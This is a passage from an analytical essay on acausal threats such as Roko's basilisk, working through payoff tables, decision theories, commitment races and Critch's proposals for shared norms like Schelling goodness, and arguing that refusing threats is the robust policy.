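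The peace treaty between the United States and Japan had a similar effect. It gave the United States certain claims if Japan later made more favourable territorial concessions to another country. In 1956, when the Soviet Union was reportedly pressing Japan for territory, the American secretary of state said publicly that he had reminded the Japanese of this clause. Schelling thinks he wanted to strengthen their resistance by making the consequences of giving in worse for them.

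In the compliance test, penalties of this kind raise *r*. The baseline *p* of 0.001 assumed that one threatener in ten makes the demand. Even if all of them made it, *p* would rise only to 0.01. It would reach 0.02 if, for example, 80 per cent of threateners made the demand and a quarter of them, instead of a tenth, carried out the threat. With a harm of 1,000 and a cost of 5, the results are:

| Who notices the demand | *p* | *r* | Expected harm avoided by complying | Worth a cost of 5? |
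|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Threateners | 0.02 | 0.001 | 19 | Yes |
| Threateners and their opponents | 0.02 | 0.016 | 4 | No |
| Many more of both | 0.2 | 0.196 | 4 | No |

Raising *p* to 0.02 makes compliance worthwhile, and raising *r* to 0.016 reverses that. Salience therefore affects the target's choice only by changing the difference between *p* and *r*. The threat in the last row is ten times as likely as in the row above, but the case for complying is no stronger.

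People who fear the basilisk argue that *r* will be much smaller than *p* because a simple threat is more likely than a threat against those who obey it. An opponent must first think of the original threat and then decide to punish compliance, so its policy takes longer to describe. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the probability, and the opponent's policy takes two extra bits. If *p* is 0.02, then *r* is 0.005, and compliance avoids an expected harm of 15, so complying is worthwhile.

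This objection is fair if there is only one kind of opponent, but the threatener may have several rivals, each with its own reason to punish people who help the threatener. With three rivals at a probability of 0.005 each, *r* would be about 0.015, and complying would barely break even. Halving the probability for every bit is also a choice of prior, and the number of bits a policy needs depends on the choice of computer. Nobody has evidence for either side's numbers, so the focal demand gives the target no clear reason to think that *p* exceeds *r* by enough to make complying worthwhile.

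Believing that other worlds exist doesn't settle this either. A commenter on *Is acausal extortion possible* calls the barriers to knowledge "severe", since we don't know that other worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. The person who raised the question found some theories of other worlds convincing and was still worried. However, a larger universe contains more opponents as well as more threateners. If it made both ten times as likely, *p* would rise from 0.001 to 0.01 and *r* from 0.0008 to 0.008. Complying would then avoid an expected harm of 2 instead of 0.2, which is still less than the 5 lost by complying.

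Schelling notes two ways a blackmailer can get around a penalty for paying. He can lower his demand until paying both it and the penalty costs the victim less than the threatened harm, or he can offer to pay the penalty himself. With *p* at 0.02 and *r* at 0.016, the target would do better to meet a demand that lowered her payoff by 3. But an acausal threatener can't tell her it has lowered its demand, and it can't protect her from an opponent in a world it will never reach.

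### Why a threat is not like a meeting

Focal points work best when both sides want to match. The two people in New York each gain if the other guesses correctly, so each tries to be easy to predict. Even a small conflict of interest can make matching harder, as the experiments with unequal prizes showed. The target of an acausal threat has a much stronger reason not to match, because she is best off if no threatener has a reason to threaten her.

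Suppose a threatener certainly exists, and keep the earlier figures: it gains 100 if she does what it wants, punishing her costs it 10, and there is a 1 per cent chance that she would do it anyway. The harm and the cost of complying are still 1,000 and 5. The threatener's decision depends on how it expects her to respond:

| How the target responds to threats | Threatener's expected gain from making one | Does it threaten her? | Her expected loss from the threat |
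|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the demand and always complies | 99 | Yes | about 5 |
| Works out the demand and complies half the time | 44 | Yes | about 502 |
| Doesn't look for the demand, or ignores it | −9.9 | No | 0 |

The target does best in the last row. Looking for the demand helps her only if she might obey it, and that possibility makes the threat worthwhile. People meeting a friend in New York have the opposite incentive, because trying to work out where the friend will go makes it more likely that they both get what they want.

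Schelling gives an everyday example of the benefits of being hard to reach. A firm that hires a debt collection agency can still send demands to its debtors through the agency, but the debtors can't reach the firm with pleas or threats.

Someone might object that the two sides do have a common interest once a threat exists. If a kidnapper has taken a child, the parents want to read the ransom note, because they would rather pay than lose the child. If the note were missing, a focal point might help them guess where to leave the money. The army commanders who both stopped at the river also had opposed aims and a common interest in avoiding a battle. So a target who believed someone had already committed to punishing her would have reason to look for the demand.

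But the kidnapper took the child before the parents started to think about the ransom. An acausal threatener has no usable hostage unless it expects the target to respond. The common interest appears only if a threat is already worth making, so it can't explain why the threatener makes one.

People who have already thought of a demand don't need to forget it, as long as they don't act on it. Schelling contrasts games of pure conflict, where each player wants to hide her strategy, with games where the players' interests partly coincide and a player can benefit from behaving in a way that the other takes for granted. A target who always ignores acausal threats doesn't need to hide this, because the better a threatener understands her, the less reason it has to threaten her.

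### When the threatener predicts the target

The compliance test takes *p* as fixed, but *p* may depend on the target's own policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a researcher who can release a virus that would cost the researcher and an AI system $150 million each. The system can stop the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

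Once the virus is running, paying seems sensible because $100 million is less than $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and therefore attacks CDT agents. A system that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus against it.

The CDT agent could try to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. But if the researcher makes the prediction from the agent's original program, a rewrite now can't cause a different prediction, so the agent sees no benefit in it. If the agent knew the virus was coming, it would even pay to avoid the rewrite, since being able to meet the demand saves it $50 million.

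Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a case they call mechanical blackmail. Blackmailers more often threaten an agent that would pay. An FDT agent refuses because it considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a refusal, including the effect on the blackmailer's prediction.

Imperfect prediction can still protect a target who refuses. Suppose threateners leave alone anyone they expect to refuse, and *p* is 0.02 for someone who refuses when they expected her to comply. If they wrongly expect a refuser to comply 10 per cent of the time, her chance of punishment falls to 0.002 and her expected loss is 2. With *r* at 0.001, someone who complies expects to lose 6, with 5 from complying and 1 from expected punishment. Refusing is better as long as threateners make this mistake less than 30 per cent of the time.

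Another disadvantage of giving in to acausal threats is that the person never receives a message, so she complies whether or not a threatener exists. An ordinary blackmail victim who has decided to give in complies only if a blackmailer contacts her.

A threatener that cannot predict individuals might threaten everyone who could infer its demand. With the same figures as before, the threat would be worthwhile if slightly more than 10 per cent of them complied. One person's refusal makes little difference to the overall compliance rate, so she might think that refusing no longer protects her.

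How she should respond depends on her decision theory. If she treats the other people's choices as fixed, her policy hardly affects *p*, and the original test still applies. If she follows EDT or FDT and thinks that many of the others reason as she does, then they will tend to refuse if she does, and the average may fall below 10 per cent. An acausal threat already assumes that decisions in different places can be connected in this way, so it would be odd for a target to accept her connection to a distant threatener but ignore her connection to people who are much more like her.

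Roko thought his machine would single out people who had considered his argument, since they could better model its program. But a threatener that targets people by what they know, without predicting what they will do, wastes resources on everyone who refuses.

### Whether a threatener would keep its word

Even if the target might comply, punishing her after she has refused only leaves the threatener worse off. Ordinary extortionists often have a reason to punish anyway, because it can make their other targets more likely to pay. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an extortionist who has to convince twenty targets that he will carry out his threats even at a loss. Suppose punishing one of them costs him 10 but makes each of the other nineteen 1 percentage point more likely to hand over 100. The punishment then brings in an expected 19, which is more than it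 costs.

An acausal threatener can't make an example of anyone, because its other targets never see the punishment, just as they never received the demand. They can only reason about whether it would punish, so the punishment helps the threatener only if those targets can tell a threatener that would punish from one that wouldn't.

Suppose the target can't tell sincere threateners from bluffers, and complies half the time with either. Using the same figures as before, a sincere threatener expects to gain 49 from the target's change in behaviour and lose 5 on punishments, for a net gain of 44. A bluffer expects to gain the full 49, so the threatener should bluff.

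Salience doesn't help the target distinguish a sincere threat from a bluff, because a bluffer would choose the same focal demand as a sincere threatener. Even if the target knows what the threatener wants, she can't infer from that what it will do if she refuses.

The target may not need to know the threatener very well, however, because she would have to be only slightly better than chance at recognising sincerity. If she complies with bluffers half the time, a sincere threatener does better than a bluffer when she complies with sincere threats more than about 55 per cent of the time. If the threatener lost only 0.01 by punishing her, instead of 10, a difference in compliance of a little more than 0.005 of a percentage point would be enough.

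The target therefore doesn't need a perfect copy of the threatener's mind, but she does need some evidence that distinguishes a sincere threatener from a bluffer. In the statement quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky allows that two AI agents might manage this if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate. A person imagining a distant threatener lacks both that knowledge and that wish, and she can't check her guesses. If her impression of sincerity is as likely to be wrong as right, a sincere threatener gets no more compliance than a bluffer.

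Some people who fear acausal threats reply that the target can ignore most of the threatener's mind. They say she needs to understand only the short piece of reasoning that leads it to punish people who refuse, which a human can follow. But a bluffer can go through the same reasoning and then disregard the conclusion. To know whether the threatener will do this, the target has to understand how the rest of its mind uses the conclusion.

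A defender could appeal to FDT and say that the target's reasoning and the threatener's decision are the same computation, so the threatener can't disregard the result without changing what the target concludes. This would work if they were the same computation. But if the threatener can disregard the result, the target has modelled a different computation from the one that determines the threatener's behaviour, and she was wrong to conclude that it would punish her. Even if they would both think of the same demand, that doesn't show that they share anything else.

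If a threatener can't send a message, its target has to infer the demand, and unless she knows the threatener in great detail, the demand will probably have to stand out. Salience may therefore be necessary for an acausal threat, but it isn't sufficient. The target has a reason to comply only if the demand also suits a threatener that would carry out its threat, and if she is sufficiently more likely to be punished for refusing than for complying, and the demand's salience isn't evidence of either condition.

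## Refusing threats and following shared norms as focal points

A target who can't work out which demand matters might still think of a rule for responding to all of them. "Never give in to threats" is an obvious candidate. Some writers go further and argue that distant civilisations would recognise a set of moral norms, including one against threatening each other.

### Never giving in

As the earlier figures showed, a threatener gains nothing by threatening a target it knows will refuse. This holds whatever the threatener wants and however much it would gain if the target gave in, so the target can adopt a policy of refusing threats without knowing who might make them or what they would demand.

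The rule of refusing threats is also simpler than any demand. To obey a demand, she has to settle on a threatener, an action and perhaps an amount. Different threateners could want different actions, but a single policy of refusal covers them all. "Always give in" is just as simple to state, but she can't follow it if two demands conflict, and it gives threateners a reason to make more demands.

The five-step argument for heeding a focal threat is based on which demand stands out most, but a threatener also has to predict how the target will respond. If refusal is the obvious response, the threatener gains nothing from even a focal demand.

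Focal points work better when the players' interests coincide, and potential targets all benefit if threateners gain nothing from threats. This matters most if a threatener can't predict how individual targets will respond, because with the earlier figures it would then threaten them only if it expected more than 10 per cent to comply. Targets who had never met could prevent the threat if 90 per cent of them each thought of the rule "refuse threats" and followed it.

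### Telling a threat from an offer

Someone who refused every conditional proposal would also refuse trade, since a trading partner helps only those who will help in return. Threats are usually distinguished from offers by a baseline: the target ends up below it if she refuses a threat and above it if she accepts an offer. Choosing this baseline raises the same problem as choosing a disagreement point in bargaining.

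Suppose a river passes one farm before it reaches another. The upstream farmer could use all the water or leave half of it, and she proposes to leave half if the downstream farmer pays her 5.

| What happens | Upstream farmer gets | Downstream farmer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer uses all the water | 10 | 0 |
| She leaves half for nothing | 6 | 8 |
| She leaves half for a payment of 5 | 11 | 3 |

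Suppose a farmer can use all the water in a river and will leave half for her neighbour only if he pays her 5. That half is worth 8 to him. If the baseline is that she uses all the water, her proposal is an offer that leaves him 3 better off. If each farm owns half the river, it is a threat to take 8 from him unless he pays 5. If he sees it as a threat and refuses on principle, he gets nothing.

His refusal doesn't deter her either, because she prefers using all the water to leaving half and getting nothing in return. A policy of refusal deters only harm that the other party wouldn't do if she had no hope of influencing anyone. This suggests using what the other agent would do if it expected to be ignored as the baseline for identifying threats. By that standard, the acausal threats in the earlier examples are clearly threats, since the threatener loses 10 by punishing the target and gains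 nothing.

This baseline has drawbacks. The target may not know what the other agent would otherwise have done. A threatener might also change its values so that it would enjoy causing the harm, and then describe sparing the target as a favour. The downstream farmer may reasonably think the baseline ignores his rights.

Disagreement about the baseline can be dangerous. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes two AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines a bully as anyone who asks for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

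The two solutions differ by only 0.35 for Alice and 0.18 for Bob. If each insists on the solution that favours them and refuses to deal with a bully, they reach no agreement, leaving Alice 1.13 and Bob 0.77 worse off than if each had followed a different solution. If they also punish each other, they lose even more.

They could avoid most of this loss by refusing bullies without punishing them, and by leaving some room for honest disagreement. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game leaves that room by ensuring that a slightly unfair offer earns the proposer only slightly less, on average, than a fair one. But such a rule works only when the players' views of fairness are close to begin with, and the two farmers' views are not.

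### Committing first

Refusal protects a target only if threateners take it into account. Before considering how a target would respond, a threatener could instead commit to punishing anyone who refuses. A target who then learns of the commitment can either give up 5 by complying or lose 1,000 by refusing.

Kokotajlo calls the general problem a commitment race. It affects agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of chicken, for example, the driver who first throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. "First" refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, which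 needn't match chronological order.

Using the same figures as before, and leaving out the small chance that the target would have done what the threatener wanted anyway, the payoffs are as follows, with the threatener's first:

| | Target has committed to refusing | Target decides after considering the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener has committed to punishing refusal | −10, −1,000 | 100, −5 |
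| Threatener decides after considering the target | 0, 0 | Depends on who commits first |

Each side wants to commit before the other does, and the worst outcome occurs if both commit without knowing about each other. They would do better collectively to learn more first, but each risks losing its advantage by waiting. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this worse, because other agents may be modelling an agent's thoughts while it is still thinking. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. He resolved to become updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit himself to anything. He also tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have put her in serious danger if she had been able to bind herself to it.

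Among many agents, either refusing threats or complying with them can persist once it is common. If nearly all targets refuse, threateners lose money by committing to punish them, so few do, and refusers lose very little. If most targets comply, threateners gain by committing, and a lone refuser whom they can't tell apart from the others expects to lose far more than she saves. A focal point could help decide whether a population settles on refusal or compliance. But a refusing population is vulnerable, because a target who faces a single threatener does better to comply if there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that it would punish her for refusing regardless of what it had predicted she would do.

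Some people object that agents clever enough to commit themselves would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo answers that they are under pressure to commit before they have thought enough to see it. Others point out that people seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous wars today. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program might do so by changing its code. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more study.

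One answer is to refuse whichever side committed first. Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore how their options came about, but a target can consider that someone committed to punishing her in order to exploit her. If threateners can predict that she will still refuse, they gain nothing by committing first. Kokotajlo seems to have followed this policy during a board game, when a friend announced a commitment to making him lose if he made a certain move and he didn't comply. However, such an agent still has to decide what counts as exploitation, and two stubborn agents who disagree about that could end up like the AI systems at war.

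*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that it can't learn anything that would pressure it into giving way. An update a few days later reports a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method could stop a slight conflict between the two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster.

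Others have suggested a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment based on what the others decide. This could start a new race over the final decisions, and agents in different worlds can't see one another's decisions. They would also have to think of the same procedure independently.

An agent could also encourage cooperation by picking the joint plan it considers best for everyone, then adopting a way of deciding that rewards the other agent most for visibly doing its part. The other agent gains by cooperating and by being easy to understand. But each agent starts from its own idea of the best plan, so they still need similar ideas of what is fair. Sceptics doubt that any simple decision procedure would do well among many different agents who can keep learning about one another.

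### What is common and what is approved

The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks people worry too much about bargains with particular agents. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that a civilisation would do better to ask what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate, since its actions could then please many of them at once. The civilisation could also help decide which norms they all follow, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose embargoes.

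Critch expects agents to use arguments rather than simulations to predict each other, because simulations of simulations could continue for ever. He appeals to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write □*x* for "there is a proof of *x*", and let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose it is a theorem that everyone will follow the norm if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*. In other words, everyone is willing to follow the norm given a proof that proving it is enough to make it happen. The lemma shows that they will in fact follow it:

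1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because anyone with a proof of *x* can add step 1 to it.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because the agents have just proved step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

The agents don't have to simulate each other, and the reasoning ends after six steps. But it works equally well for any norm that satisfies the assumption, including a foolish one. The lemma shows how agents could come to follow a norm once they all conditionally accept it, so they still need a focal point to choose the same *x*. Critics add that searching for such proofs may be impractical, and that nobody has shown how to extend the method far beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas.

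To explain which norm civilisations would share, Critch argues that common behaviour and approved behaviour reinforce each other. What most civilisations do is a focal point for what they should approve of, and what they approve of influences what they do. He thinks moral philosophers have long worked on a similar problem by asking which norms people could endorse on reflection.

Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. A boundary is an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting it means crossing only with the consent of those on the other side. "Get my consent before you enter my home" seems more important than "copy this season's fashions", and Critch thinks this is because the first norm protects a boundary. Anyone can also notice boundaries in the physical world,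 so someone thinking about such a norm can easily imagine others thinking about it too. Under the same norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations in other worlds should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

Boundaries could provide the baseline that the rule against threats needs. If everyone is entitled to what lies within their boundary, someone who demands money for not entering another person's house is making a threat, while someone who offers to paint the house for money is not. This doesn't settle the farmers' dispute, because the river crosses the boundary between them.

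### Schelling goodness

Critch developed the idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published in February 2026. For a population *P* and a multiple-choice question *Q*, he defines a new question:

*S*(*P*, *Q*) is the answer that members of *P* would most often give to *Q* if each answered separately and they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer.

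Something is Schelling-good if "good" is the answer when *Q* is whether it is good or bad and *P* includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. This is a claim about what the civilisations would say in an imaginary coordination game, so something can be Schelling-good without being good. "Good" and "bad" also have a limited meaning here. Saying that lying is bad means only that it counts against a plan, which may still be worth carrying out.

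Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from another agent's control without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has three parts:

- Any civilisation needs some stable expectations about resources, so it is easy to argue that stealing is bad. It is hard to describe a thriving civilisation whose members think stealing is good.
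- Different kinds of mind could notice this difference without help.
- Agents trying to give the same answer would expect one another to notice it, so they would all answer "bad".

He favours norms that work at every scale. If theft harms a group of people, it should also harm a group of nations or civilisations. For the same reason, he thinks it is Schelling-bad for one civilisation to threaten another in order to take its resources. If he is right, threateners and targets could both recognise a norm against threats.

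The argument seems strongest on simple questions with two possible answers. There are many more ways to divide the gains from cooperation, and agreeing that mutually beneficial trade is good doesn't settle which to choose. Critch acknowledges that simple reasons can mislead us even when there are only two answers. Suppose 10 per cent of agents answer "good" for a simple reason, 20 per cent answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 per cent answer "good" for a reason too complex for us to follow. We might wrongly conclude that "bad" was the focal answer.

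He also argues that larger groups make focal points more reliable. Someone trying to meet a friend in Paris may feel more confident about the Eiffel Tower if ten random people are also trying to guess the most popular place. As people grow more confident, more of them think the trip is worthwhile, which increases everyone's confidence further. But a larger group helps only if you know something about the people in it. Adding a million aliens wouldn't help us if we had no idea what they notice. One commenter, a Parisian, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, then asked a language model, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

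Critch replies that he relies on what civilisations need to function, not on guesses about alien tastes. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that these needs are universal. He notes that programmers often stop a malfunctioning software agent and reuse its resources without asking. In a civilisation made up entirely of agents serving one central intelligence, asking permission would waste resources, and stealing might never come up as a moral question. Critch answers that such agents may not have boundaries of their own, in which case nobody is stealing from them. This defends his claim about stealing, but doesn't settle whether such a civilisation would ever consider whether stealing is wrong.

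Another commenter objects that some civilisations might consider stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders separately, and agree that the first is bad but the second is good. Critch answers that different groups belong to a larger system, which theft between them would harm. This is persuasive for neighbours, but it is unclear what larger system would suffer when civilisations can never meet.

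An agent can also recognise a norm without following it. Critch recalls communities where most people would have said that "bad" was the expected answer about sex before marriage, even though most of them were having it. A threatener could likewise agree that threats are Schelling-bad and make them anyway. A norm against threats protects a target only if potential threateners have some reason to follow it.

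### One merged set of values

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander (2018) imagines agents whose agreement goes much further. He published the essay on April Fools' Day and presents it as speculation. It begins with two powerful AIs that meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. If both agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can avoid the war by replacing themselves with a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

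Alexander then supposes that superintelligences in different universes predict one another and, without contact, likewise join a pact whose members all adopt an average of their values. Stronger members might give weaker ones extra weight because they could have been the weak ones themselves, just as the updateless agent pays after losing the coin toss because she could have won it. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which utilitarians would call the moral law. The result would be something like a god that spans all universes and is identical with morality.

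Humans can't fully join such a pact, but Alexander suggests they could be provisional members. To reward people who behave well, the merged entity might simulate copies of them as they die and continue their lives in the simulation. He compares this to Roko's basilisk, except that the entity asks people only to be good.

If the pact formed, it would remove one reason for ignoring acausal threats, because rival threateners would have merged and their demands would no longer conflict. However, the one remaining demand would be something most people already think they should do, and much less specific than a demand to build a particular machine.

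The argument's weakest step is Alexander's claim that joining the pact is always better than staying out. In the bargaining examples, some groups could do better by leaving a general compromise, and sometimes no compromise was both stable and better for everyone. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* suggests that two superintelligences might merge their values with each other and nobody else. Agents that began with CDT might never accept acausal trade, even after modifying themselves. It is also unclear whom the pact would count. Counting every individual rewards values that lead to rapid breeding, while counting one superintelligence per universe may not give the result utilitarians want.

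A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* similarly suggests that ECL implies a single best compromise morality, because anyone who departs from it wastes gains from trade. This is plausible once the agents have agreed on how much weight each set of values gets. Before that, many weights can produce efficient compromises, and the agents have to choose the same ones. Critch adds that merging values is risky, since an agent could exaggerate its preferences to gain influence. He therefore thinks agents need norms about boundaries before they can safely merge.

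Heinen (2022) argues in *Universes Out of Sync* that trade between universes is impossible. A perfect simulation of a universe would be indistinguishable from a real one, so it would be a real universe. Real universes can't communicate, so the AI running the simulation couldn't learn anything from it. This argument seems mistaken. Alexander assumes that separate universes can't send each other signals, but an AI looking at its own computer observes part of its own universe. It learns what happens elsewhere only in the way that someone with a calculator learns what every other working calculator would show.

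Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations is stronger. Small errors would grow over time, and the AI couldn't detect them without observing the other universe. A simpler AI also couldn't keep up with a simulation of a more complex one. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to limit their complexity, but that agreement would itself require acausal trade. A defender can answer that negotiators need to predict only each other's general reasoning, as economists can predict prices without simulating every shopper. That would make broad norms easier to find than detailed bargains, but some critics think trade with arbitrary partners would require near-perfect simulation.

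Heinen also questions Alexander's assumption that everything, including consciousness, is mathematical. Without it, a simulated copy may not be conscious, which would undermine the promised afterlife. Trade between distant parts of one universe doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Norms we can't foresee

Other civilisations might share norms that we would never guess. One critic imagines that, for reasons we don't know, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals. According to Issawiki, even Alexander's merged law would probably look alien to us. If most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the pact would average those mistaken values.

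Critch expects the norms to allow for such ignorance. Almost everyone would prefer norms that civilisations can discover in the time available, so a norm that nobody could be expected to guess would make little sense. Civilisations would also have time to consider the norms and could reject them. This fits the argument about hidden demands, since punishing us for breaking a rule we couldn't infer wouldn't make us follow it. But it doesn't show that the norms we can guess are the ones most civilisations follow.

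### Strong agents and weak ones

Critics note that people often respect one another's boundaries because they could suffer for violating them. A civilisation that has nothing to fear from others has less reason to respect their boundaries. The civilisations that control the most resources may also be those that were most willing to take them.

Defenders answer that even strong agents might want insurance against stronger ones. Suppose a civilisation gives up 5 by leaving weaker ones alone and would lose 1,000 if a stronger one exploited it. Let *w* be the chance that it will be the weaker party. If its restraint guaranteed the restraint of stronger civilisations, following the norm would be worthwhile whenever 1,000*w* exceeded 5(1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is above about 0.5 per cent. If its restraint made theirs just 1 percentage point more likely, *w* would have to exceed one third.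 A civilisation that already knew it was the strongest would gain nothing from the norm unless it reasoned updatelessly, as Alexander's pact members do.

### Which boundaries count

Critics also say that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to support his claims about boundaries. He has worked on defining an agent's boundary in terms of information, and he thinks agents that persist almost always have norms that protect their boundaries. But the word "boundary" covers many things, and they can conflict. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin to save her life, and a government may cross a family's fence to protect a child. Some people think it would be simpler to talk about preferences, since our preference against intruders is already much stronger than our preference against unfashionable coats.

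The idea of boundaries is even less clear between worlds. A distant agent that simulates a person in detail crosses no physical boundary around her, but it may be doing something she would never consent to. Anyone using boundaries to tell acausal threats from offers would first have to decide whether such a simulation counts as a violation.

### Who the norms protect

The norms might protect only agents who can help set them. In the comments on *Schelling Goodness*, one reader suggests that civilisations would call it good to exploit beings with no power and no powerful friends. Another asks why a vast coalition would treat humans better than people treat oysters. Others might even conclude from how humans treat animals that we don't follow such norms ourselves.

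Critch thinks most sentient beings would want protection in case they became powerless, so they would favour mercy as a norm. He is less confident of this than of the norm against stealing, and is unsure how many civilisations would follow a norm of mercy. He also argues that giving weak beings very little moral weight is different from giving them none. Alexander's entity has other reasons to care about humans. Some of its members inherited altruistic values from their makers, and humans might one day create a new member.

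A person who fears acausal threats is one of these weak agents, and she can't be sure that distant civilisations would consider her at all. Her policy of refusing threats doesn't depend on their considering her. It works even against a threatener with no morals, if the threatener can foresee her refusal and would rather not spend resources on a punishment that gains it nothing.
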